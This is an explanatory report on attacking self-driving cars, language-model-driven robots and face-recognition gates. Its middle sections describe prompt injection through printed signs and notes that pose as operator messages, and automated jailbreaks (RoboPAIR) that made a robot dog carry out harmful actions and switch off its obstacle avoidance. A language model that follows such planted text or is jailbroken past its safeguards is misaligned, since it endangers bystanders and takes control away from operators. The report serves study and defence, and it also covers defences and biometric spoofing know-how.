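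Alternatively, an attacker can create a fake moving object farther away, because the car's software also reacts to where it predicts objects will be. The simplest prediction method multiplies an object's speed by time and adds the result to its current position. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and the fake appears 45 metres ahead and 6 metres to one side, moving towards the car's lane at 2 metres per second. In three seconds, the car will travel 15 × 3 = 45 metres and the fake will move 2 × 3 = 6 metres, so the software predicts a collision and the car may brake immediately.

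The tracker can make the attack easier by filling in frames where the fake fails to appear. But the fake still has to follow a consistent path, and an earlier study found that misleading the prediction step for six frames was much harder than for one. Zhang and colleagues think existing spoofing methods can do this, but they did not test this example on a vehicle. The random timing in newer lidars would also make the fake difficult to create.

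Whether an attack works also depends on the details of real driving software. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may make no prediction if the object is moving too slowly. One published attack relies on small errors that make a parked car appear about to move, but Apollo would not predict any movement for that car.

Hiding an object requires even more persistence, as the stop-sign tests showed. A camera may also still show the object after it disappears from the lidar data. Some attacks are designed to account for this. One alters lidar data in regions where the vehicle relies more on lidar than on the camera, and another uses a specially shaped object that fools both sensors.

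Zhang and colleagues also tried three attacks on recorded driving data, using a detector that combines cameras and lidar. When they switched a car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and the software stopped predicting its path. Delaying the lidar data by one second caused the detector to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Shifting the self-driving car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards it. They inserted these errors directly into the software, so a real attacker would still have to produce them through the sensors.

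## Can written or spoken words take over vehicles and robots run by language models?

A road-sign detector can only match camera images to a fixed list of signs, so a handwritten notice normally has no effect on it. Some newer driving programs and robots use a *vision-language model*, which works like the models behind chatbots but takes pictures as well as text. It can handle situations nobody programmed, such as a diversion explained on a temporary sign. It also makes *prompt injection* possible, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it and follow it as an instruction. Researchers have done this with photographs, in a simulator and with a model car. They have also made a commercial robot dog carry out harmful commands by speaking to it directly.

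### How a sign becomes an instruction

A vision-language model converts the picture *I* and the operator's instructions *p* into the same kind of internal numbers, and then produces its answer *y* from both:

*y* = *f_l*(*f_v*(*I*), *f_t*(*p*)).

Here *f_v* converts the picture, *f_t* converts the instructions, and *f_l* is the language model that writes the answer. This process does not reliably distinguish the operator's words from words on a wall. According to *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), such models may treat any text in view as a command without checking its origin or intent.

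A sticker attack makes a detector report the wrong sign, whereas in a prompt injection the model usually reads the sign correctly but is wrong to follow it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which another vehicle blocked a model car's way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, still gave the command to go forward, citing a sign on the vehicle. Better image recognition would not have prevented this, because GPT-4o's explanation also mentioned the vehicle and the risk of a collision.

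### The CHAI experiments

Burbano and colleagues, at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, used signs to attack GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. They tested the attacks on three tasks. In the driving task, a research program called DriveLM showed the model street photographs from six cameras and asked what the car should do. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, a drone had to find a police car, and the attacker put false markings on a civilian one.

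They designed each sign in two stages. First, another language model suggested short phrases, and the researchers tried them on the target model and fed back the results. An optimiser then chose the phrase and colours that maximised

Σ 1[*f*(*p*, *g*(*Iᵢ*, *s*)) = *yᵢ*′].

Here, *s* is the sign's design, *g* adds the sign to picture *Iᵢ*, and the sum counts the pictures for which the model *f* gives the answer the attacker wants, *yᵢ*′. One design had to work on many pictures, as with the stickers for road signs.

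This is a black-box attack, but it assumes the attacker knows the standing instructions the vehicle gives its model and can practise on the same model. Practising is easy with GPT-4o because anyone can query it online.

The table gives the share of new pictures, not used to design the signs, for which the model gave the attacker's answer:

| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attack |
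|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing, simulated pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car, simulated pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Model car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Model car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5 often chose the dangerous action even without a sign, so adding one raised the rate of that choice by only about 18 percentage points in the driving test. The researchers suggest GPT-4o was easier to attack because it reads text better.

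UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, as does the paper's introduction. But the highest tracking rates in the paper's results tables are 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL2.5, both on pictures used to design the signs.

Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task, poorly chosen words in optimised colours fooled GPT-4o 6.3% of the time. Better words in plain colours fooled it 25.5% of the time, and optimising both words and colours raised the rate to 72.75%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the driving model's answer, although the researchers showed this with example scenes and did not give success rates by language. Passers-by might be less suspicious of a sign in a foreign language.

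For comparison, the researchers tried a wordless printed pattern in the landing task, using a third model whose internals they could inspect. The pattern worked 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%.

Most of these results are component-level successes, because the researchers scored the model's answer to a picture. The model-car percentages also come from photographs taken by the car's camera, so they count commands to proceed, not collisions. In a drone simulator, however, the researchers ran full landings. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with a sign.

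### Which words do models follow?

CHAI may overstate how easily a sign overrides an order. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out that CHAI asks the model a question, such as what the vehicle should do, without first giving it an order that conflicts with the sign. A robotaxi normally has a route to follow, so Chang and colleagues gave seven models an explicit instruction and put conflicting text in the picture. Harmful text succeeded at most 11.5% of the time in what appear to be their image-editing cases. They found more vulnerability in household robot tasks.

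Some models resisted harmful text only because they ignored text in pictures. GPT-5 followed none of the harmful text in those cases, but it followed only 3.7% of the helpful text, such as legitimate warnings. A car that behaved this way would ignore fake diversion signs, but it might also ignore real ones.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, looked more closely at wording. They photographed a robot arm's workspace with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on the table, then asked a model which item to pick up and where to put it. They ran 5,670 trials, some with a harmless note, without moving the arm. The attack notes succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

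Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that imitated a message from the system, the operator or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. Giving the model a full sorting rule made it fail more often, because a note could then replace the rule. Gemini's overall failure rate was 41.2% with the rule and 21.3% with the simplest command.

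In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these show that the model had read the text. Qwen mostly didn't mention the notes, and the researchers suspect that a more eye-catching note would work on it more often.

Newer models are not necessarily safer. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable devices, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found that those with stronger reasoning were not necessarily more robust. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), researchers fed the text of false notices directly to language models that control robots. They call the attacks' success rates an upper bound, because a real robot would sometimes misread the notice.

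### Spoken commands and RoboPAIR

An attacker who can give a robot orders can use a *jailbreak* instead of a sign. Makers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak words a request so that the model accepts it anyway. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, which automates the search for such wording. One language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, a third model scores how harmful the answer is, and a fourth checks whether the robot could carry it out. The first model then uses the scores to try again, for up to ten rounds.

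The researchers tested three systems, each with seven harmful actions and five attempts at each:

- Dolphins is a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The attackers had full access to it. It accepted 5 of 35 plain requests and all 35 from RoboPAIR, but it only wrote driving plans for recorded video and controlled no vehicle.
- The Jackal is a wheeled research robot made by Clearpath, here with GPT-4o as its planner. The attackers knew the planner's instructions and design but could not alter the robot's sensors or low-level controls. Acceptance rose from 1 of 35 to 35.
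- The Go2 is a robot dog that the Chinese company Unitree has sold since 2023, with GPT-3.5 handling its voice commands. The attackers had no inside access and read their requests into Unitree's phone app. Acceptance rose from 3 of 35 to 35, and an attempt counted only if the robot physically carried out the action.

The attack on the Go2 therefore worked against a complete commercial system. The attackers still needed access to the robot's voice controls, which a passer-by with a sign would not have. Wojcik (2024) reported in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* that the team informed the makers before publishing.

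The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) fairly objects that methods like RoboPAIR need significant access to the target. It also objects that they take a lot of computing, but attacking the Go2 took very little. When the robot refused a harmful request, the researchers repeated the request without the incriminating details, and the robot complied in 34 of 35 attempts. Walking forward is harmless unless someone is in the way, so training a model to refuse harmful text may not make it refuse the movement.

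### Models that produce movement directly

The systems in CHAI and RoboPAIR choose an action or write a plan, and other software carries it out. A *vision-language-action model* combines these jobs in one network. At each moment *t* it calculates a movement *aₜ* from the current picture *Iₜ* and the instruction *p*:

*aₜ* = *f*(*Iₜ*, *p*).

The model applies the same instruction to every new picture, so one altered instruction can affect the robot's whole path. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) redirects the robot by rewording its instruction. It also describes earlier work in which text added once, at the start of a task, kept influencing the robot as the scene changed. These attackers need access to the instruction itself, as in a jailbreak.

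Printed patterns without words can also mislead these models. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents one attack against several model designs and reports that it worked on real robots. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made natural-looking patches that steered robots towards movements the attacker had chosen, in simulation and physical tests.

*Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites other studies with even more dramatic results, including patches that reduced a robot's task success to zero and textured objects that caused failure up to 96.7% of the time. But a robot can fail its task, for example by dropping a cup, without the attacker having taken control of it, so these failure rates are weak evidence of how often an attacker could choose the robot's movements.

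In similar research on self-driving vehicles, *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines attacks on Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model that also reasons about the scene.

### What a language model controls in a commercial vehicle

The danger to a commercial vehicle depends on what its language model can control. If the model only answers passengers' questions, a prompt injection may produce a wrong answer. If it can set the destination, the car may go to the wrong place. If it chooses manoeuvres, a sign might make the car drive on when it should stop, though other software in the car may override the model.

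The Go2's language model directly controlled the robot's movement. The model's built-in instructions listed 24 functions it could call, including walking and sitting down. Neither CHAI nor RoboPAIR tested a car on sale to the public or a working robotaxi.

Burbano and colleagues justify testing standard models by stating that commercial autonomous vehicles allow their use. They cite the documentation for PX4, an autopilot program for drones. This documentation supports the claim that a developer could connect such a model to a drone, but not that carmakers have let one control a car.

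### Defences against injected text

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against the same printed notes. They told the model to ignore text in the picture, asked it in a separate query to check its plan against the original command, or covered all detected text before the model received the picture. The attacks then succeeded at these rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
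|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering the text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text in the pictures stopped the notes from working, but a robot that can't read is little use for sorting medicines or finding a warehouse shelf. The tests also used notes designed before the defences existed. An attacker who knew about the defences might write a note that the second check accepts, or make letters that the text detector misses but the model can still read.

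Chang and colleagues tried to build a system that follows useful signs and rejects harmful ones. One model extracts any instructions from the scene, a second judges whether to follow them or the user, and a third makes the plan. With GPT-5, the system raised the share of helpful text followed from 3.7% to 97.0%, and it still followed no harmful text. With DeepSeek's smaller model, it followed only 38% of helpful text.

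Burbano and colleagues did not test any defences. They argue that a system could require proof of who wrote an instruction only in a closed setting, such as a home where it can identify everyone. On a public road, a vehicle may have to obey a stranger directing traffic around a crash. They conclude that the system should check whether an instruction fits the situation and the system's task, whoever gave it.

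A separate safety system could also stop a dangerous movement after the language model has accepted a bad instruction, provided the model can't disable it. But Robey and colleagues got the Go2's language model to switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in front of it.

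## Can a face-recognition gate be fooled?

A face-recognition gate only has to decide whether one person may pass, so its job is narrower than that of a robot run by a language model. Testers have used printed photos or fake video to fool related products, including phones, door locks and a bank's identity check. Airport gates differ from those products because they usually have staff nearby and a camera that the attacker doesn't control. The best-documented weakness of passport gates is the photo in the passport, which a fraudster can doctor long before anyone reaches the gate.

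### From a face to an open gate

Before a gate compares a face with its records, *liveness detection* usually checks that the camera has captured a live person and not a photo or mask. A trained network then converts the picture into the list of numbers used for the comparison, called a *template*. Templates come out similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of two people. The software scores how similar the new template *a* is to a stored template *b*, and opens the gate if

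*s*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *τ*.

The operator chooses the threshold *τ*. Raising it keeps out more strangers but also shuts out more authorized people, such as someone who has aged since enrolling.

A system's *false match rate*, *f*, is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. A passport gate makes a single comparison, between the traveller's face and the photo stored in the passport's chip, so someone using a random stranger's passport would match with probability *f*. A gate that identifies people by face alone has to search all *N* enrolled people, and any of them could produce a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an outsider matches somebody is about

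1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 people enrolled, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is about 9.5%. To reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in a billion. It is much easier to ask people for a card or PIN first, so that the gate only has to check one claimed identity.

Some strangers look more alike than others, which the formula ignores. In a US government test of software that compares selfies with identity documents, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher for demographically similar people than for random pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. If every enrolled person resembled the outsider that closely, the 9.5% would rise to about 67%. A real workforce is more mixed, but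 a thief can choose to steal the passport of someone who looks similar.

These figures describe people who are not trying to deceive the system. An attacker at a gate tries to push the score for somebody else's template above *τ*. Someone avoiding a police watchlist tries to keep the score for their own template below *τ*, which would not help at a gate because it stays shut unless it finds a match.

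### Photos, screens and masks

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the camera a photo, screen, mask or other artefact in place of the real person. The artefact has to pass both liveness detection and matching. A good photo of an enrolled person will usually match because it shows the right face. Most of the protection therefore has to come from liveness detection.

Face recognition is easy to fool on many phones. Adam Speight, of the UK consumer group Which?, reported that a printed photo of the owner unlocked 133 of the 208 phones (64%) the group had tested since October 2022. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

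Most of the Android phones use an ordinary camera, which records a face and a photo of a face in much the same way. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots to measure depth, and Which?'s *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* reported that no printed photo had fooled it. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 instead use flat pictures and better software, and Speight rates them as safe enough for payments. A solid copy of a head is a harder test than a photo. In 2018 a Forbes reporter used a 3D-printed copy of his own head to unlock four Android phones, but it didn't unlock an iPhone X, according to the World Economic Forum (2018).

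Phone makers knowingly accepted some of this risk. Motorola told Which? that its face unlock is mainly for convenience and recommended a PIN or password for more security. Android also stops other apps from using the weakest kind of face unlock to sign people in. A border agency has different priorities, so the 64% figure can't be used to judge how easily its gates can be fooled.

Door locks are a closer comparison because they let people into buildings. Consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 30 smart locks and opened three of them with photos, according to OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China*. Some of the 30 may not have used face recognition, so the failure rate among those that did could be higher than one in ten. Copied key cards were a more common weakness and opened 12 of the locks.

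SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo* reported that an engineer involved in the test blamed makers who lower the recognition threshold to make doors open faster. If he meant the matching threshold *τ*, that explains only part of the problem. A low *τ* helps a stranger who looks a bit like the owner, but a clear photo of the owner should match even when *τ* is high, so the three locks needed a better liveness check.

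### How well liveness detection works

At some countries' border control points, the cameras have no liveness sensors, so software on a server has to judge from the picture alone whether the face is genuine. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested this kind of software for NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, running 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 images of genuine faces.

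Liveness software's *miss rate* is the share of attacks it accepts as genuine, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine people it takes for attacks. Making the software stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate, so the researchers compared miss rates at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%. They suggest limiting false alarms in this way where fraud is rare, such as at automated border gates.

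The table shows the lowest miss rate that any algorithm achieved on still images:

| Attack | Posing as someone else | Avoiding recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photo or screen, edges and hands out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

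NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. It published error rates for the others without describing them, so that developers would not tune their software to particular attacks.

The table makes the technology look better than it is, because it gives the best result in each row, often from different algorithms, while a gate operator normally buys only one. Only a small percentage of the algorithms showed notable ability to detect attacks. Stricter settings would not have solved the problem, because even the best algorithm would have had to reject 20% of genuine users to catch 99% of the type 4 attacks by people posing as someone else.

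But the test excluded depth sensors, infrared light and instructions to blink or turn the head, any of which a gate might use. Combining the scores of four good algorithms also worked better than the best single algorithm against every attempt to pose as someone else.

A more recent test for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared 18 systems for checking identity remotely, as a bank does when a new customer sends a selfie. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that liveness detection performed far worse than face matching. Twelve systems were *passive*, meaning that they only analyse pictures, and just one of these met the department's limit for missed attacks. That system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

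The other six systems were *active*, meaning the user has to do something, such as turn their head. One missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Another met all the department's limits but took 23 seconds per person on average, which would be slow for a busy gate.

A low miss rate protects a gate better than it protects an app. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that someone attacking an app can try repeatedly, easily and in private. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, at least one of 40 attempts would succeed about 50% of the time. Attempts that repeat the same trick are unlikely to be independent, though, and an app can lock the account after a few failures. At an airport gate, a person who held up a mask 40 times would almost certainly attract attention.

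Poor conditions make liveness detection less reliable for genuine users too. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 volunteers taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting with staff helping, seven systems kept that rate below 3% on all three phones. Only four did when volunteers took their own pictures through an automatic app, and only one did in dim light.

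Howard and colleagues didn't test any attacks, so their results don't show that a mask works better in the dark. The risk is indirect, because an operator with a long queue of wrongly rejected people may make the liveness check less strict, which lets more attacks through. Airports can at least control the lighting at a gate, which a bank can't do in its customers' homes.

### What a liveness certificate covers

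Vendors often support their claims with a laboratory's letter confirming a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness detection and reporting its errors. These letters can be very specific. One from the US laboratory iBeta (2025) covers version 1.0 of an identity-checking application from Transmit Security, used through the Safari browser on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, and lists the versions of the phone's operating system and the application's server software.

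Results from one phone may not carry over to another. In tests by Howard and colleagues, one system wrongly rejected 66% of genuine users in dim light on an iPhone 14 but only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A fixed gate has its own camera and lighting, so a letter about a phone application is weak evidence of how the gate will perform.

The standard also covers only what someone presents to the sensor. A letter doesn't show how often the matching software mistakes one person for another, or whether an attacker could replace the camera's video or break into the gate's software. Each letter covers one product, so it doesn't show how that product compares with others.

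Paravision, a face-recognition company, calls iBeta's tests a baseline and the DHS comparison the "gold standard" for buyers. It has an interest in saying so, because it supplied the only passive system that met the DHS limit for missed attacks. The point is still reasonable, because a head-to-head test can reveal differences that separate iBeta letters wouldn't show.

### Passport photos made from two faces

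A *morph* is a photo that blends two people's faces so that it resembles both. Suppose somebody who can't travel under their own name has an accomplice with a clean record. The accomplice applies for a passport with a morphed photo, and both of them may then be able to use the passport. If *m* is the template of the morph, and *a* and *b* are the templates of the two people, the attack needs

*s*(*a*, *m*) ≥ *τ* and *s*(*b*, *m*) ≥ *τ*.

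Liveness detection doesn't help here, because the traveller is a live person showing their real face. Checking that the passport is authentic doesn't help either, since the government issued it. The deception took place when the accomplice applied for the passport.

NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation measures how often a morph matches both of the people blended into it, with *τ* set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that Mei Ngan of NIST presented results at a workshop in May 2026 showing that leading developers' software had become much better at recognising genuine faces over seven years, but hardly any better at rejecting morphs. Better matching may not solve the problem by itself because a morph contains real features of both people. Software that can recognise someone despite ageing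 and bad lighting may also recognise them despite the blending. Ngan hopes that work on telling twins apart will also help with morphs.

Separate morph detectors come in two types. A *single-image* detector looks for traces of blending in the submitted photo, so a passport office can use it on an application. A *two-image* detector also compares the photo with a trusted picture, such as one taken live at the gate.

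Single-image and two-image morph detectors both worked badly in 2020. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when limited to a false alarm rate of 1%. The one exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique. It did much worse once the same morphs had been printed and scanned, as happens in countries that accept passport applications by post. The best two-image detector missed 16% or less, but only when allowed to wrongly flag one genuine traveller in ten.

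By May 2026, one of the leading two-image detectors could catch about 72% of morphs with a false alarm rate of 1%. This is a big improvement, but false alarms are still a problem because morphs are presumably rare. If 10 of every 100,000 travellers carried a morphed passport, the detector would catch about 7 of them and flag about 1,000 innocent people. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. Single-image detectors still have trouble with unfamiliar morphing methods.

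Some border gates record a short video of each traveller, which gives a face-morph detector more images to examine. Nicolo Di Domenico of the University of Bologna described a method that uses these videos and gives less weight to blurred or badly lit frames, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. A 2026 competition for such methods drew 24 valid entries.

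Passport offices could significantly reduce the threat by not letting applicants supply their own photos, according to *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* (Ngan and Grother, 2025). The change would take years to have its full effect, because passports already in circulation would remain valid until they expired.

In a 2020 laboratory exercise, McAfee researchers tried a related trick, using an image-generating network to alter a passport-style photo so that face-recognition software mistook a person on an imaginary no-fly list for an accomplice. They did not test a working passport gate. Biometric Update's *McAfee points to a potentially scary problem with facial biometrics* noted that the plan depended on many lucky assumptions, including that the government had no picture of the banned traveller. McAfee itself thought a human agent would very likely notice.

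### Patterned glasses

Adversarial examples can also work on faces. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed computer-designed patterns on the frames of glasses. Wearing them, a person could prevent a face-recognition model from identifying them, or make it identify them as a particular other person. The method resembles the one for road-sign stickers, which borrowed its penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. It searches for the pattern *δ* that, within the area *M* of the frames, maximises

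*s*(*g*(*x* + *M* · *δ*), *b*),

where *g* converts the picture *x* into a template and *b* is the template of the person to imitate. To avoid recognition, the attacker instead minimises the similarity to their own template.

This was an early white-box attack under laboratory conditions, and it is weak evidence that a modern gate can be fooled, because the patterns might transfer as badly as the road-sign stickers did to commercial cars. Imitating a particular person is also harder than avoiding recognition, because the template has to move close to one target's, not just away from the wearer's own. At a border gate, staff can defeat the attack by asking the traveller to take the glasses off.

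### Video inserted behind the camera

In an *injection attack*, the attacker replaces the camera's video with fabricated video. Liveness software that looks for the edge of a screen or the texture of paper may then find nothing wrong, because no screen or paper was in front of the camera. Phones and home computers are the obvious targets, since the attacker owns the device. Ngan, Grother and Hom noted in 2023 that a fake camera on a personal device was hard to distinguish from the physical one, and they left injection out of their liveness tests.

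Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, used this method to open a real bank account for a person who didn't exist. He invented a face with AI image tools, and the bank's identity check accepted it, according to ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* adds that he doctored an identity document and injected a video to pass the liveness check. He then closed the account and told the bank, which has since blocked the method. Face matching could not have caught the fraud if the document and the video showed the same invented face.

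Moore's attack succeeded against a complete commercial system, but one that customers use alone on their own devices. In his opinion, asking people to blink or turn their heads no longer offers meaningful protection, because fake video can now imitate both. But one successful attack on one bank can't show how many others would have failed.

In his other demonstration, Moore spoke to security staff about a controlled test and had himself added to a face-recognition watchlist at a busy London railway station, which Biometric Update identified as Waterloo. When he walked through the monitored area, the video showed the actor Tom Cruise instead, and the system did not flag Moore.

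Face-swapping software replaced Moore's face "in the camera feed", in WeLiveSecurity's words, after the camera had filmed him and before the recognition software received the picture. He wore no mask or special make-up. An ordinary passer-by could not have altered the feed this way. The recognition software was right not to match Tom Cruise's face to Moore's template. The test showed that face recognition can't be trusted if someone has altered the video it receives, but it did not show that a wanted person can walk past a station camera unnoticed.

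An airport gate's camera is part of a machine that the airport or border agency controls. To insert video, an attacker would need access to the camera's connection, the gate's computer or the network between them. Anyone with that access might not need a fake face, because they could attack the gate's software instead.

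## Can a gate be opened by attacking its software instead?

An intruder who controls a gate's software doesn't have to fool its camera, and researchers have found ways to open doors by attacking the software of several commercial products. Most of the flaws were missing passwords, unencrypted messages and other mistakes that web developers learned to avoid years ago, rather than weaknesses in face recognition. However, the attacker usually needed a connection to the building's internal network first, and most of the tests took place in laboratories.

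### The parts behind the camera

A typical face-recognition gate has a terminal at the door, a database of enrolled people, a management server, and a relay or controller that releases the lock. The terminal takes a picture, and either the terminal or the server compares it with the database. A match triggers a command to open the lock. Administrators enrol and remove people, and the server copies the changes to every terminal.

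An attacker who uses a photo or mask is trying to change *a*, the template of the person at the gate, so that it matches a stored template *b*. Someone who can write to the database can change *b* instead, by enrolling their own face or putting it in an employee's record. The software then recognises the intruder correctly, so more accurate face matching wouldn't help. An administrator may also be able to lower the matching threshold *τ* or switch off liveness detection, and anyone who can send the open command can skip the comparison. An attacker who can only read the database can copy photos and templates, but can't open a door with that access alone.

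Doors that use badges can have the same weakness. In 2017 David Tomaschik, a Google security engineer, examined the company's door system, made by Software House. Naked Security's *Knock, knock* (2018) reported that the system's devices sent a fixed encryption key over the network and didn't check who had sent a message, so Tomaschik could impersonate a device and unlock doors, or stop others from unlocking them. Software House released a corrected version in February 2018, but the older units had too little memory to run it.

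In that system, the equipment at the door sent the badge's details to a separate unit, which decided whether to open it. Many face-recognition terminals are powerful enough to make that decision themselves, which is faster and avoids sending every picture across the network. But this means a device at the entrance, where strangers can reach it, may hold the list of faces and control the lock.

### Four face-recognition devices

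The security company Trend Micro published tests of four of these products in 2020. Ciancaglini, Costoya and colleagues, in *Identified and Authorized*, set them up on an isolated network with their management servers, and recorded the traffic between the two. They then tried the same kinds of attack on each product:

| Device | Add a person | Copy face photos | Impersonate the server |
|---|---|---|---|
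| ZKTeco FaceDepot 7B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hikvision DS-K1T606M | No | Yes | No |
| Telpo TPS980 | Yes | Yes | Difficult |
| Megvii Koala, offline version | Yes, at the tablet | Yes | Yes |

The ZKTeco terminal sent its messages unencrypted, and its server identified it only by a secret code attached to each one. The researchers read the code from the traffic and used it to pose as the terminal, register a person who didn't exist and make that person an administrator. The code stayed valid for at least two weeks. The server would pass the new record on to every other terminal at the next update.

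The Telpo device encrypted its traffic, but the researchers needed only the device's serial number to get its administrator password from the maker's cloud service. All devices in a customer's account shared that password. The serial number was on the back of the device, so a passer-by couldn't read it off a wall-mounted terminal.

The Hikvision terminal was the most resistant to attack. The researchers could not add users because its message format was undocumented, but they could still extract new employees' details and pictures from the traffic. An undocumented format only slows an attacker down, so a team with more time might have got further.

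In the offline version of Megvii's product, a Samsung tablet took the picture and a server did the face recognition. The server accepted a photo from any computer posing as the tablet, and the sender could switch off liveness detection. An attacker could therefore open the door by sending an employee's photo, with nobody in front of the camera. An attacker could also skip the photo and send an open command directly to the relay at the door, which accepted one from any computer on the network. The tablet's power cable also carried its network connection, so a person at the door might be able to reach the network without entering the building.

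Owners could not count on a quick repair. Trend Micro reported the ZKTeco flaws in December 2019, and the maker had not confirmed them when the disclosure deadline passed in April 2020. According to Trend Micro's list of the vulnerabilities, ZKTeco later offered an update for one of the two flaws. For the other, which let an attacker reuse the secret code, Trend Micro recommends a firewall in the list but mentions no update. Megvii confirmed the relay flaw and said that it no longer made the affected product and that newer ones had a patch, but Trend Micro could not verify this. Ciancaglini and colleagues mention no fix for the Telpo or Hikvision devices.

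### The ZKTeco terminal with 24 flaws

Four years later, Kaspersky reported 24 vulnerabilities in another ZKTeco terminal, which recognises faces but also accepts passwords, electronic passes and QR codes. Securelist's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, an article on Kaspersky's research site, divides them by type:

- 7 let an attacker overflow the program's memory
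- 6 let an attacker insert commands to the database, known as *SQL injection*
- 5 let an attacker run commands on the terminal itself
- 4 let an attacker write files
- 2 let an attacker read files

In both SQL injection and prompt injection, a system treats an outsider's text as an instruction. But programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending that text to the database separately from the command.

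The terminal's software lacked this protection, and the researchers used a malicious QR code to get accepted as a legitimate user. This took only a few moments at the terminal and no network connection. According to Kaspersky (2024), the terminal treated the code as if it came from the last authorised person.

Most of the other flaws required network access. The password for the terminal's management connection was a number of at most six digits, and by default there was no password. An intruder could use the flaws to enrol strangers, delete employees or copy the user list. They could also take full control of the terminal and attack the company's other computers from it. Kaminsky (2024), in *Hidden dangers of biometric authentication devices*, points out that such a terminal has no security software of its own, which makes it a good hiding place for an intruder.

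Kaspersky also described how an attacker might use stolen records to fool the camera, by downloading an employee's photo, printing it and holding it up. This would work only if the owner had turned off the terminal's heat detection.

The researchers had a new terminal to themselves, with administrator rights, and read its software directly from a memory chip. A real attacker could buy the same model and prepare in much the same way, and would then need far less access to the terminal they attacked.

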